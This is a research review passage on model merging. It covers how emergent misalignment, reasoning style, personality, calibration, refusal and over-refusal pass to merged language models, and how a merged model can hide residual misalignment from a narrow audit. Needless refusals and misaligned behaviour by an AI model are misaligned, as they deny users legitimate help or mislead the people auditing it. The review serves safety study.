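There is good evidence that separately trained misaligned models have something in common. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that different misaligned fine-tunes converge on the same direction in the model's internal signals, and that this direction can be used to control the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components by fine-tuning three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each version they ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information between positions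 in a text, by how far each pushed the base model's signals in the misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three versions.

Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with the base model's reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect on average. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one version into another, which restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. These final tests used only nine prompts, and the medical version had written the answers for the preference tests, which may exaggerate the similarity.

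In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers removed a small set of directions from a model's internal signals throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The removed directions overlap with the direction that represents the model's usual assistant behaviour, so removing them may have changed more than misalignment.

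None of these three studies merged models, and they found the common element in internal signals rather than in task vectors. Their findings make the algebra above a plausible explanation of Zhou and Rodolà's result, but nobody has yet tested it, for example by removing the common part from two misaligned adapters before merging them.

### One misaligned parent

Zhou and Rodolà also merged each misaligned adapter with benign ones, such as an adapter for mathematics. In the main experiments, they rescaled the benign adapter to match the misaligned one in size, so that neither would dominate. When the two were merged in equal shares, only about 1% of the broad misalignment remained, so a trait can almost disappear even when its parent contributes half of the merge.

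The trained trait faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. With the bad-medical adapter for Qwen2.5 14B and a benign share of 40%, the merged model retained 37% of the harmful medical behaviour but only 10% of the broad misalignment. Across the four adapters and a range of shares, the trained trait was significantly better preserved in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment was significantly better preserved in none. Most of the other six comparisons had either too little dilution to show a difference or so much that both traits were nearly gone.

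A yes/no cut-off can make a smooth change in scores look like a sudden loss. Zhou and Rodolà therefore recounted the same answers with stricter and looser cut-offs for alignment and coherence. Between 19 and 22 of the 28 comparisons remained significant, and still none reversed.

The traits faded in much the same order whichever benign partner was used. The order was the same with a random adapter, and when Zhou and Rodolà scaled down the misaligned adapter without adding a partner. The amount of dilution, however, depended on the partner. Without rescaling, a mathematics adapter gave much the same results as before, but an adapter for retrieval tasks, which had a strong aligning effect, removed both traits at a share of only 10%.

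The merge rule also mattered. The table shows retention for Qwen2.5 14B at different benign shares, with the emergent trait first and the trained trait second.

| Merge rule | 10% benign | 20% benign | 30% benign | 40% benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 85% / 85% | 55% / 70% | 34% / 50% | 5% / 28% |
| DARE | 86% / 85% | 56% / 76% | 30% / 55% | 7% / 33% |
| Largest changes only | 76% / 82% | 40% / 70% | 20% / 44% | 5% / 20% |
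| DARE with TIES | 55% / 73% | 39% / 59% | 13% / 36% | 2% / 18% |
| TIES | 48% / 66% | 26% / 50% | 8% / 30% | 1% / 9% |

These figures come from smaller samples than the main experiment's, which may explain why the weighted average at 40% differs from the 10% and 37% given above. TIES was designed to protect each parent's skills, but here it removed more of both traits than the other methods did. A developer who wants to keep a trait that only one parent has would do better with plain averaging or DARE.

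Zhou and Rodolà's result appears to conflict with that of Soligo and colleagues, who report that general misalignment is more robust to disturbance than narrow misalignment. *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, an earlier post on that work, describes the comparison. The researchers trained one model to give bad advice only on medical questions and another to be misaligned in general. When they added noise to both, the narrow model's fit to the training data worsened faster. Zhou and Rodolà compared two behaviours of the same model, so both findings can be true. A generally misaligned model may keep giving bad medical advice under more noise than a narrow one can, and its medical behaviour may still outlast its broader misalignment when the whole update shrinks.

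### Missing changes and weakened changes

To find where in the weights the traits lie, Zhou and Rodolà kept either the largest changes in each misaligned adapter's update or the same number chosen at random, and reset the rest to zero. They did this without merging the adapter with another. The emergent and trained traits were retained as follows.

| Changes kept | Qwen2.5 14B, largest | Qwen2.5 14B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, largest | Llama 3.1 8B, random |
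|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82% / 94% | 48% / 67% | 115% / 105% | 36% / 59% |
| 50% | 88% / 94% | 1% / 7% | 87% / 99% | 1% / 6% |
| 25% | 74% / 86% | 0% / 0% | 57% / 80% | 0% / 1% |

Keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved most of both traits, which rules out the idea that misalignment depends on many tiny changes. Random deletion was far more destructive and also removed the emergent trait first. In a larger run with five levels of deletion and three random draws for each model, the trained trait survived better in all 30 cases, and significantly better in 24. With 60% of the changes kept, the trained trait was still at about 30% in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while the emergent trait never exceeded about 10%. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the trained trait, unlike the emergent one, is stored redundantly, so many different subsets of the changes can produce it.

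Random deletion was destructive in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment but does little harm in DARE, which deletes most changes at random. The difference is probably that DARE rescales the surviving changes, a step Zhou and Rodolà don't mention in their deletion experiment. If each change survives with probability k, deletion alone shrinks the average signal to k times its original strength. Rescaling restores that strength but amplifies the random noise by the same factor, so the signal is no cleaner. If a model works with rescaling and fails without it, it likely failed because the update had become too weak.

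Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared the internal signals of a mathematics model before and after dropping changes, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.85 when they dropped half of the changes and 0.68 when they dropped 90%. With rescaling, it stayed above 0.95 even at 90%.

Zhou and Rodolà's results support the same conclusion. Keeping a random 60% of the changes without rescaling leaves about 60% of the update's strength, as does a merge with a 40% benign share. For Qwen, the random deletion left at most about 10% of the emergent trait and 30% of the trained one, while the merges left 5% to 10% of the emergent trait and 28% to 37% of the trained one. If the missing changes were themselves the problem, merging with DARE should also have done more damage than plain averaging. It did not, but this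 evidence is weak if DARE dropped only a few changes.

In the deletion experiment, the emergent trait may therefore have faded first because it needs a stronger update, not because it is stored less redundantly. Zhou and Rodolà could tell the two explanations apart by repeating the experiment with rescaling. If lower redundancy is the cause, the emergent trait should still fade first.

Keeping the largest quarter of the changes preserved more of both traits than keeping a random three quarters, and the strength of the retained update cannot easily explain why. In the other models that Zhou and Rodolà studied, the largest quarter held between 49% and 69% of the squared length of the update's components, while a random three quarters would hold about 75%. Either large changes matter more than their size implies, or the misaligned adapters concentrate their changes more than those other models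 do.

Weight changes kept for their size should not be rescaled like those kept at random. Yu and colleagues kept the largest 30% of the changes in some 7B models, and the mathematics model scored 46.7% on GSM8K. When they also divided the remaining changes by 0.3, as DARE would, the score fell to 0.4%. The largest changes already make up most of the update, so more than tripling them makes the update too large.

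### A skill that neither parent has

To study a trait missing from both parents, Zhou and Rodolà used activation oracles. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). A program records activations from the model under study, adds them to the oracle's own activations at marked positions, and gives the oracle a question in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on tasks including answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying the text it had processed, and predicting the words before or after a passage.

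The oracle was then tested on 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. It identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that also uses the model's internals. The oracle's training had included no activations from fine-tuned models, so extracting secrets counts as an emergent trait.

Zhou and Rodolà trained oracles on single tasks and another oracle on the tasks combined. The jointly trained oracle extracted 23.7% of the secret words, while no weighted merge of two single-task oracles extracted more than 12.6%.

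Part of the advantage of joint training could come from having more data. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B by adding a new task while keeping the total number of examples at 400,000. The oracle improved on most tests, so training on more varied tasks helps even without more data. They also found that oracles trained on a single task were sensitive to the learning rate. On a different secret, the user's gender, the best learning rate gave 91% accuracy and the second best gave 65%. Better-tuned parents might have produced a better merge.

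Zhou and Rodolà explain the shortfall geometrically. Any weighted merge of two models adds aτ₁ + bτ₂ to the base, where a and b are numbers chosen by the developer. All such combinations lie on a plane through the base model, called the span of the two task vectors. The update from joint training does not have to lie on that plane. It can be written as

τ_joint = aτ₁ + bτ₂ + r,

where the first two terms are the closest match on the plane and r is the remainder that no weighted merge can supply. For example, if the single-task vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the joint one is (1, 1, 2), the closest merge is (1, 1, 0). It captures a third of the joint vector's squared length and misses the change to the third weight entirely.

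In the real oracles, the plane captured only 30–40% of the joint update. Zhou and Rodolà attribute the secret-word skill to the remainder, r, which is more concentrated in large weight changes than the part on the plane. In Qwen3 8B, the largest tenth of the changes in r accounted for 48% of its squared length, against 38% for the part on the plane. TIES and DARE can leave the plane because they treat each weight separately, but nothing in either method directs the merged model towards r.

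The geometry proves that a weighted merge cannot reproduce the joint update, but the merge might still have the joint model's skill, because different weights on the plane might also produce it. For example, in the two-weight toy network that illustrated interference, suppose the strength of a trait is the product u × v. The parents (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0. Adding both task vectors in full scores 1, and averaging the parents gives (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.25.

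Both merges have a trait that neither parent has, contrary to the rule proposed by Zaman and colleagues. The score also depends on the scaling coefficient. In a weighted average with shares s and 1 − s, the score is s(1 − s), which never exceeds 0.25, so a developer who tried only averages would miss most of the effect.

This network shows only that Zhou and Rodolà's result is an empirical finding about the oracles they merged. It is an illustration, so it gives no reason to expect that merged language models often gain new abilities. Zhou and Rodolà's advice that a desirable emergent capability "cannot be assembled from parts that individually lack it" is stronger than two kinds of oracle can support.

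### Auditing a merged model

A merged model can look safer than it is because some traits fade before others. According to the post on narrow misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice typically gives misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad answers to about 60% of medical ones. If a merge retained 10% of the first trait and 37% of the second, as in Zhou and Rodolà's example, the rates would fall to about 4% and 22%. An auditor who asked only general questions would find the model nearly harmless and miss the bad medical answers.

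A model with a low score may also still have the tendency in weaker form. In the same post, researchers trained models to give bad medical advice while penalising changes in other fields. Some models trained with a mild penalty showed no misalignment on general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. An auditor who has the base model could try the same with a merged model by multiplying its task vector by a coefficient above one. This may not work if the benign parent actively counteracts the misalignment, since scaling would strengthen both.

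Developers also can't rely on audits of the separate parents. A harmful tendency in one parent may nearly vanish in the merge or remain almost intact, depending on whether the other parents share it. The toy network raises the possibility that two harmless parents could produce a harmful merge, though no one has yet demonstrated this for misalignment. Developers can avoid guessing by testing the merged model itself, both in each parent's field and on general questions.

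Zhou and Rodolà merged only models trained with adapters, which leave some parts of a model untouched, and full fine-tunes may behave differently. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the loss barrier between adapter-trained models stayed moderate even after heavy overtraining, and suggests that the adapters' low rank keeps the models close to the base. Fully fine-tuned parents could drift further apart, and then even a trait they share might not survive merging.

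The misalignment results also cover only two base models and two kinds of bad advice. Soligo and colleagues call this kind of misalignment robust, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. In those experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect was largely due to differences in answer length. Benign adapters also differ in such features, so some of the variation between merging partners may have little to do with what they were trained to do.

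## How safety behaviour, style and other dispositions pass to merged models

A parent's dispositions don't all fade at the same rate as its share of a merge falls. Broad misalignment, for example, can fade before the narrow harmful habit that came with it. More ordinary dispositions, such as reasoning at length, sounding outgoing or refusing dangerous requests, also fade at different rates. A disposition can weaken in proportion to the parent's share, disappear abruptly at a particular share, or disappear after slight dilution. Only tests at many shares can tell these patterns apart.

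### The DeepSeek R1T Chimera

The Chinese company DeepSeek released two models in early 2025 that differ sharply in style. R1 writes out its reasoning between two special markers before it answers, while V3-0324 answers more directly. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3 and have 671 billion weights. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues merged the two into the DeepSeek R1T Chimera at the German firm TNG and describe the method in *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

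The parents are mixture-of-experts models. In 58 of their 61 layers, a small component called a router selects 8 of 256 separate blocks of weights, called routed experts, to process each token (a word or word fragment). Other parts, including the attention tensors and a set of shared experts, process every token. The Chimera combines unmodified copies of all R1's routed experts with everything else, including the routers, from V3-0324.

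Klagges and colleagues write that the Chimera inherits "only the routed expert tensors" of R1, which makes R1's contribution sound small. But these tensors are most of the model. DeepSeek's design uses 37 billion weights for each token. If R is the number of weights in the routed experts and S is the number in the rest, both in billions, then

R + S = 671 and (8 ÷ 256) × R + S = 37,

which makes R about 654. More than 97% of the Chimera's weights come from R1, but only about 55% of the weights that process any one token do.

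Before building the Chimera, Klagges and colleagues averaged the parents' weights in many different proportions. They measured reasoning by the mean score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The mean rose gradually with R1's share, and none of the merged models was broken.

Whether the merged models closed their reasoning passages changed abruptly with the R1 share. The researchers started every answer with the opening marker and counted how many answers contained the closing one. Models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced it, and those with a smaller share generally didn't. Answer length also rose steeply around equal shares. When the researchers averaged only the routed experts, the closing marker appeared at about the same share, but the answers were much shorter.

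In another series of equal-weight merges, they averaged only the tensors that differed most between the parents and kept V3-0324's version of the rest. As they averaged fewer tensors, the answers grew shorter, but the reasoning score held steady until they began to leave out many of R1's routed experts. They concluded that the routed experts are central to R1's reasoning and can work with V3-0324's other tensors. The Chimera takes all its routed experts from R1 and its other tensors from V3-0324.

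The finished model scored about as well as R1 while using about 40% fewer output tokens, so a merge can separate a parent's skill from its long-windedness. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers only AIME 2024, MT-Bench and the programming test BigCodeBench. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Klagges and colleagues also tested only full merges and merges of the routed experts. Testing the reverse combination, V3-0324's experts with the rest of R1, would show whether the other tensors are enough to make a model long-winded.

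### How a smooth change in weights can flip a behaviour

Part of the explanation for the sudden appearance of the closing marker may lie in how language models choose tokens. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the gap between two scores sets their relative probability. If the only options are to close the reasoning passage or to continue it, then

probability of closing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)),

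where d is the score for closing minus the score for continuing. Suppose d rises steadily from −10 to +10 as R1's share goes from 0 to 1. The probability of closing is then 2% at a share of 0.3, 12% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. A program that always picks the likelier token would switch from never closing the passage to always closing it at a share of 0.5.

Small changes in the odds at each step also compound over a long answer, because the odds of one passage against another are the product of the odds at each step. If a slight change in the weights makes each of 100 steps 5% more favourable to the first passage, its overall odds rise by a factor of about 130. A model can therefore move quickly from one style of answer to another as its weights change, even if no single choice changes much.

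However, each question can have its own threshold. If these thresholds are spread evenly between shares of 0.2 and 0.8, the average over many questions changes gradually, even though each answer flips. The average changes abruptly only if most questions flip at nearly the same share, as they seem to have done for the closing marker. Recording the marker's probability at each share, instead of only counting answers that contain it, would show whether the underlying preference changes smoothly.

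*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a hidden behaviour crossing such a threshold. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a reasoning passage. When users turn reasoning off, the prompt contains an already closed reasoning passage, and the original model never produced another closing marker in 1,260 answers. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning with reasoning turned off, then multiplied the resulting task vector by various coefficients. When they scaled the vector up, the resulting models began to produce the marker at about the point where the reasoning mode would put it, although the training had not rewarded it.

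Their accuracy on AIME problems rose to as much as 0.72, close to the 0.74 that the original model scored with reasoning turned on. The update seems to have strengthened a disposition the model already had. This experiment scaled one model's update rather than merging two parents, but a merge that changes a task vector's coefficient uses the same arithmetic.

*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) also reports both gradual and abrupt changes when merging reasoning models, including distinct "phase changes" between models that answer directly and models that reason first. Some of the merged models were both more accurate and more efficient than their reasoning parent. The researchers suggest that merging approximates stopping partway along a training path from one parent to the other.

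*The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) describes merges of a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on open-ended questions. Most features of the merged models' reasoning style shifted smoothly as the parents' shares changed. On the MMLU-Redux test, the more common style in several opposing pairs switched when the parents had nearly equal shares. A gradual change can also produce such a switch. If one style falls steadily from 80% of answers to 20% while its opposite rises from 20% to 80%, the two are equally common at the midpoint.

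A mathematical argument in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) concludes that an average of an instruction-following model and a reasoning model is safe, in the sense that

loss of the average ≤ the worse parent's loss + ε,

where ε is a small error. The proof assumes that any two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are linearly mode connected, which is usual but not guaranteed. Even if the bound holds, it limits only how badly the merged model performs. It doesn't determine which parent's style appears, so a sudden switch in behaviour is compatible with a low loss throughout.

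Merging is not always the best way to shorten a model's reasoning. Klagges and colleagues cite earlier work in which merges of models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights struggled to reason well while giving much shorter answers. They also cite a comparison by the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, in which fine-tuning with a penalty for long answers produced more efficient models than merging did.

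### Personality vectors

Personality is a useful test of gradual inheritance because psychologists already score it on continuous scales. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one high and one low for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They trained each version on 10,000 dialogues, then subtracted the base model's weights to get its personality vector. To score a trait, they interviewed the model using a standard questionnaire and had a GPT model rate the answers from 1 to 5.

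Researchers added one trait vector at a time to the base model, with scaling coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0. The coefficient and the trait's score had a correlation above 0.9. Coefficients above 1 made the trait stronger than in the fine-tuned parent, while scores on a standard instruction-following test stayed stable. Agreeableness scores could range from 1.1 to 4.9.

These results show a steady change but not strict proportionality. The base model already scored 4.24 on agreeableness, so the score had much more room to fall than to rise. A correlation can also be high when a trait rises quickly at first and then levels off near the end of the scale.

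Combining traits was harder. Sun and colleagues merged one vector for each of the five traits in all 32 combinations of high and low, with coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4. Under task arithmetic, the average correlation between coefficients and questionnaire scores was 0.58. DARE raised it to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt did better, at 0.83. On a separate measure based on the vocabulary of the models' self-descriptions, DARE and prompting were about equal, at 0.30 and 0.29.

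The fall in correlation from above 0.9 to 0.58 overstates the interference between traits, because the coefficients covered a much narrower range in the combined merges, which tends to lower a correlation. But some interference is likely. The cosine similarity between personality vectors was above 0.3, probably because they all also encode a conversational style. If five vectors of equal length each have a similarity of 0.3 with the others, their sum is about 48% longer than if they were at right angles. Merging them therefore adds up the shared style, while the separate traits interfere with each other.

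Subtracting a vector did not reliably produce the opposite trait. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait's score, but in their detailed results all five scores fell below the base model's. For example, subtracting the low-openness vector lowered openness from 4.24 to 3.44. The models also began to say they had no feelings because they were AIs. Subtraction had apparently weakened their ability to hold a personal conversation, which would affect every trait's score.

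Personality vectors carried over to other fine-tunes of the same base model. Adding the high-extraversion vector to a model that played Beethoven raised its extraversion from 2.4 to 3.9. The same vector raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean fine-tune and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one, although the vector's training dialogues were in English. The low-extraversion vector had little effect in the Korean and Chinese models, lowering their scores only to 3.00 and 2.13. Personality vectors also changed how a vision-language model described photographs.

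In the role-playing, Korean and vision merges, Sun and colleagues scaled the personality vector by 1.4 and the other fine-tune's task vector by only 0.6. The results show that a personality can appear in a merged model when its vector is strengthened and the other is weakened, but not that both fine-tunes' effects would persist with both vectors at full strength.

### Merging an aligned model back towards its base

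Instruction tuning and other training that makes a model helpful and safe can also make it overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this ideal, with zero meaning perfect calibration. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

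In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged aligned models with their own pretrained bases, mainly by SLERP. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B. The calibration error comes from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Hu and colleagues treat a higher score on ToxiGen, a test about hateful language, as safer. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, so a lower score is safer.

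| Aligned model's share | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained base) | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.173 | 35.5% | 43.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6% | 58.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| 1 (aligned model) | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4% | 56.4% |

A merged model inherits overconfidence roughly in proportion to the aligned model's share of the merge. An equal merge retains 47% of the calibration error that alignment added, and one that is 90% aligned model retains 80%. Accuracy on the same questions can exceed that of both parents. The equal merge scored 44.1%, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the aligned model.

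Giving the base model a share of only 10% in the merge lowered the ToxiGen score from 86.4% to 58.2%, so the merged model kept about 35% of the gain from alignment. But it kept 98% of the gain in instruction-following, so a developer who checked only instruction-following would think that alignment had survived almost intact.

The ToxiGen result may not mean that the merged model writes more hateful text. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic output, but in the standard version in the evaluation software they used, the model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a given statement is hateful. Gemma's score stayed within 0.1 points of 43.2% from the pretrained base to the equal merge, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to nearly every item. The relative probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" could have been changing gradually over this range without changing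 the answers.

Hu and colleagues conclude that merging never makes a model less safe than its publicly available base, but their figures contain small exceptions. With Qwen2.5 7B, the base scored 60.3% on ToxiGen, while every merge scored between 57.8% and 59.3%. On WMDP, for both models, some merges scored about two points higher than either parent. Hazardous knowledge therefore changed little across the sweep. It comes largely from pretraining, unlike a style of response, and both parents have it.

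Merging with the base also reduces instruction-following more in some models than in others. With Llama 3.1 8B, a 10% share of the base lowered the IFEval score from 73.0% to 39.2%, so the merge retained only 48% of the gain from alignment. Qwen2.5 7B retained 65% in the same test. A base share that works well for Gemma may therefore work poorly for other models.

Scaling the alignment task vector beyond its original length also damaged the model. With a coefficient of 1.1, Gemma 3 12B still scored 75.4% on IFEval, but at 2.0 it scored 10.4%, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. Personality vectors could be scaled by the same coefficient without similar damage. This may be because a personality vector comes from a narrow fine-tune of an already aligned model, whereas an alignment vector contains all the changes since pretraining.

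### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers often want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but training for one goal can hinder another. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging separately trained models with training one model on a mixture of data. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on pairs of answers in which a judge had marked the better one. Three versions were each trained for a single goal, and two were trained for helpfulness and one other goal. They then merged all five.

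Yang and colleagues' summary score averages the percentage improvements in the three goals. With Llama 3, the best data mixture gained 10.2% over the original model and the best merge gained 15.0%. With Mistral, the best mixture gained 1.5% and the best merge 3.4%. Both of the best merges used RESM, a rule they designed that rebuilds each task vector from its main directions and adjusts each parent's influence layer by layer. Plain averaging gained 7.4% with Llama 3 and almost nothing with Mistral.

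The harmlessness score is the average of two tests, and the separate scores show where these gains came from. SALAD-Bench measures safety on harmful requests. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a higher score means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
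| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

With Llama 3, most of RESM's advantage over the best mixture comes from fewer needless refusals. It did slightly worse than the original model on harmful requests. The fewer needless refusals help users, but the summary's description of the result as a 35% gain in harmlessness could mislead readers.

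The same distinction matters for the finding that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Honesty training lowered the average harmlessness scores of both Mistral and Llama because they refused more innocent requests, but it improved their results on SALAD-Bench. Harmlessness training reduced Mistral's honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0, but Llama's only from 53.5 to 53.3, a drop that could easily be noise.

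Honesty did not pass reliably to the merged models. The honesty-trained Mistral scored 65.2 on honesty, but every merge, including the plain average, scored below the original model's 62.2. With Llama 3 and the same kinds of training data, the plain average scored 57.8, higher than the best of its five parents (56.0). The ranking of merge rules also differed between the two model families. DELLA with TIES, a relative of DARE, gained 11.1% with Llama 3 and 0.7% with Mistral.

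### Refusal after merging

In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues warned in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that popular merge rules pass on misalignment along with expertise. Newer measurements suggest that the damage depends heavily on how firmly the base model refused harmful requests before merging, and that even a harmless specialist model can weaken the safety of a poorly aligned base.

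In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a benign mathematics adapter to three chat models, using four merge rules and coefficients from 0.2 to 1. They gave each merged model the same 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 17%. Merging in the mathematics adapter lowered both rates at every coefficient, to as low as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama.

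That apparent improvement came mostly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so the merges probably had little effect on real safety. Mistral 7B was less safe to begin with, and merging raised its rate of harmful answers from 48% to between 51% and 65%. Merging in a mathematics adapter raised Mistral's rate almost as much as merging in a model that other developers had deliberately "uncensored". In the other two models, the rate rose steadily with the uncensored model's coefficient, reaching 61% in Qwen and 54% in Llama. The four merge rules gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

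Earlier research cited by Ma and colleagues found that the first few tokens of an answer largely determine the rest, which is one reason refusal can be fragile. A reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, so a small change in the first token's probability can change the whole answer. The point at which the answer switches differs between requests, so the refusal rate over hundreds of requests can still change gradually. Tests with fixed requests don't show how a merged model would respond to someone trying to get round its refusals.

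Refusal can also displace a subtler safety skill in a merged model. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade the harmfulness of medical requests from 0 to 3, and another to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two in equal shares.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests answered |
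|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The plain average retained 88% of the refusing parent's gain but only 16% of the grading parent's. The refusing parent had been trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its task vector was four to five times longer in every layer. TIES, which favours large changes, used the refusing parent's sign in 73.5% of the cases where the two parents' signs differed. A direct conflict between the task vectors is unlikely to explain the difference in retention, because they were almost at right angles.

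To test the role of size, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on as many examples as the grading parent. With plain averaging, the merged model still graded only 10.5% of answers correctly. DARE with TIES raised this to 20.0%, but refusals fell to 29.2%, about the base model's level. Size therefore seems to explain only part of the loss. The retrained parent also refused less often before merging, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

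The merged models may still recognise harm and have only stopped reporting it, although Choudhary and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of the ability to recognise harm. Guessing among four grades would give about 25%, and the base model scored 0.3%, so it was presumably not giving grades in the expected form. A model that refuses a request also gives no grade, even if it could have judged the harm correctly. Comparing the probabilities that a merged model assigns to the four grades would help to show whether the ability was lost or suppressed.

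A merged model can fail safety tests that all its parents passed, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*.

Some researchers use merging to restore safe behaviour. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports that interpolating between a specialist's task vector and an alignment vector makes the specialist safer while preserving its usefulness. *SafeMERGE* describes a more selective method, which merges a fine-tuned model's layers with those of a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned layers have moved away from safe behaviour.

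Making a model refuse harmful requests more often without refusing innocent ones may require similar selectivity. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) made one task vector to strengthen safety and another to reduce needless refusals. They found that ordinary merge rules did not resolve the conflict between the two. Their own rule prioritises weights that are important to only one of the vectors. With Llama 2 7B Chat, it reduced harmful answers under attack from 24% to about 7%, and needless refusals on one test from 8.0% to 3.3%.

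## Evolutionary search and repeated merging

Every merge rule has some numbers that the developer must choose, such as each parent's share, and the best values are hard to predict. An evolutionary search automates the trial and error by making many merged models, testing them, and basing its next attempts on the ones that scored best.

In a recipe search, only the recipe evolves, and every candidate comes from the same original parents. In repeated merging, merged models become the parents of later merges, so their weights go through several rounds of arithmetic. This affects inheritance because repeated averaging gradually erases the differences between models.

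### How a search evolves a recipe

Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Mergenetic*, present a software library for recipe searches, built on MergeKit. A search has five steps.

1. Encode. The program writes each recipe as a list of numbers, called a genotype, such as the parents' coefficients and the fraction of changes to keep. It starts with random lists.
2. Build. It merges the parents according to each recipe.
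3. Score. Each merged model takes a test, and its score is the recipe's fitness.
4. Select and vary. The program favours high-scoring recipes, combines pairs of them (crossover) and makes small random changes (mutation).
5. Repeat. The new recipes go back to step 2, for a fixed number of generations.

The program then rebuilds the best models and tests them on questions that played no part in the search.

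Suppose a recipe consists of one coefficient for each of two parents, and the recipes (0.3, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.5) both score well. Crossover could produce (0.3, 0.5), and mutation could change that to (0.32, 0.5). The program then builds the new model from the two original parents, not from the earlier merges, so damage to the weights in one merge doesn't carry over to the next.

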